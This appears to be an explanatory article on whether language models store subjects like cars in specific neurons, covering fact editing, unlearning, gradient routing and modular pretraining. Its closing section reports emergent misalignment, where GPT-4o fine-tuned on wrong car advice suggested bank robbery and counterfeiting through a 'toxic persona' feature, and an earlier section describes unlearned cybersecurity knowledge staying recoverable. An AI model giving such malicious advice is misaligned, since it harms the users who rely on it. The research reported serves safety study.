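| Neurons trained | Llama2-7B accuracy | Qwen2-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Most active for the concept | 0.67 | 0.77 |
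| All except those | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.58 | 0.71 |

This experiment has the random control that DSMoE lacks, and training the active neurons gave the best result in both models. But the test had only 100 questions, ten for each of ten concepts, so the gains are about seven and five questions, and the paper reports spreads of 0.1 to 0.3. Specialisation also barely changed, with PSS in Qwen2-7B rising from 0.124 to 0.133. This is decent evidence that new facts about a concept are easier to add through neurons that already respond to it. It doesn't show that specialisation made the answers better, because the choice of neurons could have improved learning and raised PSS separately.

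One of Hong and colleagues' side results supports the idea of disturbance more directly. In several models, switching off the top 5 to 10% of neurons for one concept raised accuracy on unrelated questions slightly above the intact model's. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that there was less interference from irrelevant information. In Llama2-7B, though, 5 to 10% is roughly 15,000 to 30,000 neurons, far too many to be about Barack Obama alone. They also chose neurons by the size of the difference in activation, regardless of which group was higher, so the set can include neurons that are more active on the unrelated questions. For this result, they don't report a comparison with a random set of the same size, which would be easy to run and especially useful for this question.

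### "You are an automotive engineer"

Chatbot users can't delete experts, but they can start a prompt with "You are an automotive engineer". This sentence can only change which features and neurons become active, so at best it makes the model use knowledge it already has.

Telling a model that it is an expert seems to do very little for its factual accuracy. In 2024, Mingqian Zheng and others tried 162 roles on several families of open models and found that adding a role didn't improve answers to factual questions overall. *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, tested newer models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For nearly all of them, being told that they were experts in the subject of the question made no significant difference. Roles with little knowledge, such as a toddler, tended to lower the scores. A role can therefore stop a model from using some of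 its knowledge, but an expert role doesn't seem to give it access to any more.

Asking a model to answer as an engineer can change the style of the answer, including its vocabulary, how much detail it gives and what it assumes. These changes may be useful, but the role can also make a wrong answer sound more authoritative.

Exam questions usually make their subject clear, so these tests provide little evidence about names with several meanings. The engineer role might well steer the model to the carmaker in "Who founded Lincoln?", but asking "Who founded the carmaker Lincoln?" is more direct. To check whether the role helps with their own car questions, readers can ask each question in three separate chats, one with the engineer role, one with a pastry chef role, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length.

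## Can a subject be confined to one part of the model, or removed from it?

Developers can confine most of a subject to a small part of a model, but only if they control which weights learn from which texts during training. Removing a subject from a model that has already learned it is much harder, and most attempts seem to hide the knowledge rather than erase it. Changing a single fact is easier than either, though a successful change is little evidence of where the model keeps that fact.

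### Changing the maker of the Golf

Kevin Meng and others introduced the best-known editing method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first located facts with causal tracing. In the running example, researchers would give the model "The company that makes the Golf is" and record its internal vectors. They would then run the prompt again with random noise added to the vector for "Golf", making "Volkswagen" unlikely. In further noisy runs, they would restore one recorded vector at a time. If restoring the vector at a certain token and layer brings "Volkswagen" back, that vector carries information the answer needs. In GPT-type models, the feed-forward layers that mattered most were in the early and middle part of the network, at the last token of the name.

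ROME changes a fact in one such layer. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, it treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. In a feed-forward layer, $W$ is the last matrix, the key is the list of neuron activations at the name, and the value is the vector that the layer writes. To move the Golf to Toyota, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Toyota" and adds a correction $\Delta$ to $W$, so that the Golf's key $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

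$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k_*}.$$

The vector $u$ has one entry per neuron and determines how far the edit spreads. For another name with key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$(v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{u^{\top}k}{u^{\top}k_*}.$$

If the fraction is 0.3 for the Polo, another Volkswagen, the output for the Polo shifts 30% as much as the output for the Golf, and the model might start attributing the Polo to Toyota too. ROME sets $u$ to keep such changes small on ordinary text.

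The edit changes only one layer, but it can slightly alter thousands of neurons there. To each neuron's output vector, it adds the same vector multiplied by that neuron's entry in $u$. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the model keeps its knowledge of the Golf in a small set of neurons.

Meng and others tested ROME on thousands of facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning could make GPT-J give the new answer every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the questions about related names wrong. With ROME, the model usually gave the new answer even when the question was reworded, and its answers about related names usually stayed the same. The edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the name, which causal tracing had also identified. Meng and others took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

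### Where a trace points and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and others, tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where its trace is strongest, which is early for some facts and later for others. This would be expected if a trace shows where a fact is stored, but the paper found otherwise. Some layers were better to edit than others for nearly all facts, and knowing a particular fact's trace hardly improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed.

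The two results are compatible. On average, traces highlight roughly the same layers where edits succeed, but that could be because those layers are generally a good place to influence what the model retrieves about a name, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

Hase and others add that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component had to be changed, or that edits work better where the localisation method gives a higher score. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch compared edits at localised places with edits elsewhere. They tested truthfulness rather than single facts, and found that the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as retraining the full model.

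Editing methods have continued to improve without settling where facts are stored. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET are newer methods that build on the same finding about early and middle layers, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). An engineer can use them to make the model name a different maker without knowing where that fact is stored, and a successful edit doesn't show where the model keeps its knowledge of cars.

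### Hidden or removed?

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole subject from a trained model, usually by training it further until it does badly on that subject. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, instead removed the neurons that mattered more for a chosen ability than for the model's overall performance. One could try to cut out a car region the same way, but Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite research in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly. They suggest that the right parts to remove may be very hard to identify after training.

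Further training has a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap found that most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge. They studied publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cybersecurity. The methods that generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden response that certain text triggers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before.

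Some of those rankings may not reflect knowledge, because a right answer can also sound more natural than the wrong ones. Testing a model that never learned the subject would show how often this happens. Still, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result from Microsoft in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. They changed the questions and prompts and found that information could be recoverable after standard tests had suggested it was gone.

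One possible reason is that the methods leave some of the knowledge untouched. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that some remains in the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its starting vector. The vector for "gearbox" probably links the word to cars before the next layer runs, so a method that changes only the later layers would leave this link in place.

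If an ablation switches off 500 neurons and the model then fails every question about cars, it may have lost the knowledge or only its usual way of reaching it. Retraining the model on a few texts about cars, then testing it on car facts those texts don't contain, would help to tell which. An article on gearboxes can't teach the model which company makes the Golf, so if the model can answer that after retraining on the article, the knowledge was probably still there.

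### Choosing where a model learns

Developers can try to create a region for a subject during training instead of searching for one afterwards. In training, the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm uses the error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Normally, every text can change every weight used in the prediction. Gradient routing, a method developed by Cloud and colleagues, blocks some of these changes depending on the text.

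In its simplest form, the developer supplies a mask $m$ for each piece of text, with a 1 for every unit that may pass learning signals back and a 0 for every other unit. The layer's activations $a$ become

$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The prediction is therefore exactly what it would have been without the mask. Only the learning changes.

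Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, " California", to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens whose output vectors pointed most strongly along that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", although none of these had been routed. Adding a number to the coordinate made the model write about California.

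By analogy, a developer who routed only "gearbox" might also collect "clutch" and "axle" without having to list them. But it would be hard to control what else the region included. It might well take in tractors and wind turbines, just as routing "California" also collected Texas and Florida.

Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. Loss rose by 1.69 nats on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at that point the neurons were at least as important for ordinary text as for virology.

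After a short repair on ordinary text and some retraining on two virology texts, the loss on virology was still 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation gave almost the same result (0.17), so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology text. The lasting effect was fairly specific to the subject but small, since an increase of 0.18 nats makes the right token about 17% less likely on average.

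### Biology in 64 neurons per layer

A later method reduces the damage by preparing the model for the deletion. In selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed in a project with Anthropic, the developer reserves some neurons and attention heads for a subject before training. Three rules then decide what each text can change:

| Text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
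|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | Off | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The first rule lets the model use general knowledge, such as English grammar, when it trains on a biology text, without storing any biology in the weights that hold that general knowledge. The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved part, so deleting that part later disrupts the model less.

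Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment.

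After the deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than either of the filtered models, even though neither had been trained on those articles. This is because Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, and an article on a medicine or a nature reserve contains some biology. A filter that removes only biology articles leaves this material for the whole model to learn. With selective masking, the reserved part seems to learn much of this material, which is then deleted with it.

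The model did better on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the one with the strict filter, but worse than the one with the lighter filter. On general subjects, it did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation (the paper also gives 6%). So keeping biology apart didn't improve the model on subjects like history or geography, as it should have if biology had been interfering with them. The filtered models did improve slightly on general subjects, but they had used the training time saved on biology to train on other articles.

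The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology. The model with the deleted part needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered one. It may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability, and the lightly filtered one eventually relearned biology at about the same pace as the model with the deleted part.

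### How unlabelled text finds its way

If a developer fails to label a text about cars, training on it can change all the model's weights. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the reserved neurons still do most of the learning, an effect they call absorption. These neurons first learn something useful about the subject from the labelled texts. When the model then trains on an unlabelled text about the same subject, they are active and improve the prediction. That leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the model learns less of the same thing.

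Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish text. This leak was smaller in larger models, at sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text also updated the reserved weights much more strongly than unlabelled English text did.

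Spanish is an easy case, because languages tend to occupy separate neurons even without such help. The missing labels were also chosen at random, whereas real labelling errors follow a pattern. A classifier for car texts would recognise road tests but miss court rulings on recalls. The reserved neurons might then never learn anything that helped with the rulings, and the general weights would learn from them instead.

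### A switch for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. For each subject, its method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer. When the model trains on a virology text, it makes predictions with both the general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights, and sometimes updates only the module. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with any combination of modules.

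They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text, a much smaller share than biology had in Wikipedia, so this test is more relevant to cars. Deleting a subject's module reduced the model's ability to predict text on that subject nearly as much as leaving the text out of training, and performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run provides 16 possible versions of the model.

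Roland and colleagues also trained a model without the four subjects and then taught it each one in a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. Deleting an adapter removed its subject about as well as deleting a module did. The adapters did worse when several were on together. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM isolated the subjects better than both adapters and filtering.

The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues measure a model's loss by how much training an ordinary model of the same size would need to predict text on the removed subject equally well. Larger models lose more by this measure, though they are still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. General text teaches a model a good deal about any subject, and this would be especially true of cars, which turn up in novels, news reports and insurance contracts.

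Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company hasn't used the method in any of its production models and may never do so. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Like Shilov and colleagues, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or complete tasks. Even if the deletion were clean, a model could still use information in its prompt, so one without its car module could name the maker of the Golf if the prompt included a brochure.

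### Experts trained apart

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to build regions, since they already consist of separate blocks. In DEMix, a design from 2021, developers sort the training text by subject, and only the matching expert in each layer processes it. In FlexOlmo, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI, different organisations train experts on their own data without sharing it, then join them to an expert trained on public text. Users can leave out any expert they don't want.

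FlexOlmo shows that experts trained separately can work together. Adding them to the public model improved its results on 31 tasks by an average of 41% (relative). The combined model also did better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. A carmaker could contribute an expert trained on its repair manuals and withdraw it later.

Withdrawing the carmaker's expert would remove what the model had learned from the manuals, but not its other knowledge of cars, because the public expert was also trained on text about cars. The carmaker's expert would also contain more than knowledge of cars, because each expert starts as a copy of the public expert's feed-forward layers and so includes much of the general machinery.

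Cloud and colleagues' experiments show how much the strict separation matters. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the models' ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the DEMix expert for forest stories improved the model's predictions on them. The general expert had learned from the unlabelled ones, and absorption couldn't prevent this because the two experts never worked on the same text. Gradient routing did better than filtering here, although it also made the model worse on other stories. The conference abstract *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes combining the two approaches by applying gradient routing to the experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

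In topographic models such as TopoLM, the developers don't choose what a patch of similar units is for, and units outside a car patch can also learn about cars. Removing the patch could therefore leave plenty of knowledge about cars in the model. A set of neurons reserved for cars could contain most of that knowledge even if the neurons were scattered across the layer.

### Could an ordinary model have done the same?

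The models with reserved neurons show that a transformer can hold most of what it learns from biology articles in a small fraction of its neurons and remain nearly as good at everything else. So the architecture doesn't force a model to spread a subject widely. If ordinary models do so, the cause must be something about how they learn, such as the similarity of the texts, as the Houston researchers propose.

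Absorption might also create a region without any labels. Suppose a few neurons happen to become useful for car texts early in training. They would then reduce the error on later car texts, learn more from them, and leave less for other neurons to learn. But ordinary training has no rule that stops general neurons from learning about cars at the same time, or that trains the model without its car neurons. The early advantage could grow into a region, or it could disappear as shared neurons learn about cars too. We can't learn which happens from experiments that use labels.

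To test whether ordinary training breaks up such regions or just rarely forms them, one could train a model with neurons reserved for biology, remove all masks halfway through, and continue with ordinary training. If biology stayed in the reserved neurons, regions would be stable once formed, and ordinary models would lack them because they rarely form. If biology spread to other neurons, ordinary training would be breaking the region up.

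### Wrong advice about car maintenance

Without such masks, training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, for example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions on car maintenance, wrote wrong answers to them with the help of a language model, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. They did the same for seven other subjects, including health, law and mathematics.

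They then gave the models 44 prompts on matters such as health, money, politics and power, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work. The model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. This spillover is called emergent misalignment. Wrong advice on each of the eight subjects caused it to a similar degree, but correct advice on the same subjects didn't, so it was caused by the errors and not by the subject.

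Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find which features in GPT-4o's middle layer had become more active after the fine-tuning. They then tested whether adding or subtracting these features changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect represented what they call a toxic persona, and several others represented sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

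Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its training text, including some who give bad advice. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make wrong answers about brakes more likely, but it also makes bad advice about other subjects, such as banks, more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

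None of the ten features that Wang and colleagues selected is about cars, but they chose features for their effect on misalignment, so a feature for brake pads would have been left out even if the fine-tuning had changed it. The spillover also varies between models. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully also described themselves as harmful, while others still described themselves as aligned.

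A repair experiment suggests that narrow training changes both shared and subject-specific parts of a model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and briefly trained it on correct health advice. Afterward, only 0.5% of its answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a model they had repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have corrected what the two subjects share, but not everything specific to code. One could repeat this with the car model by repairing it with health advice and then asking it how often to change the brake fluid. If it no longer recommended robbing banks but still got the brake fluid wrong, the remaining error would be a good place to start looking for neurons specific to cars.
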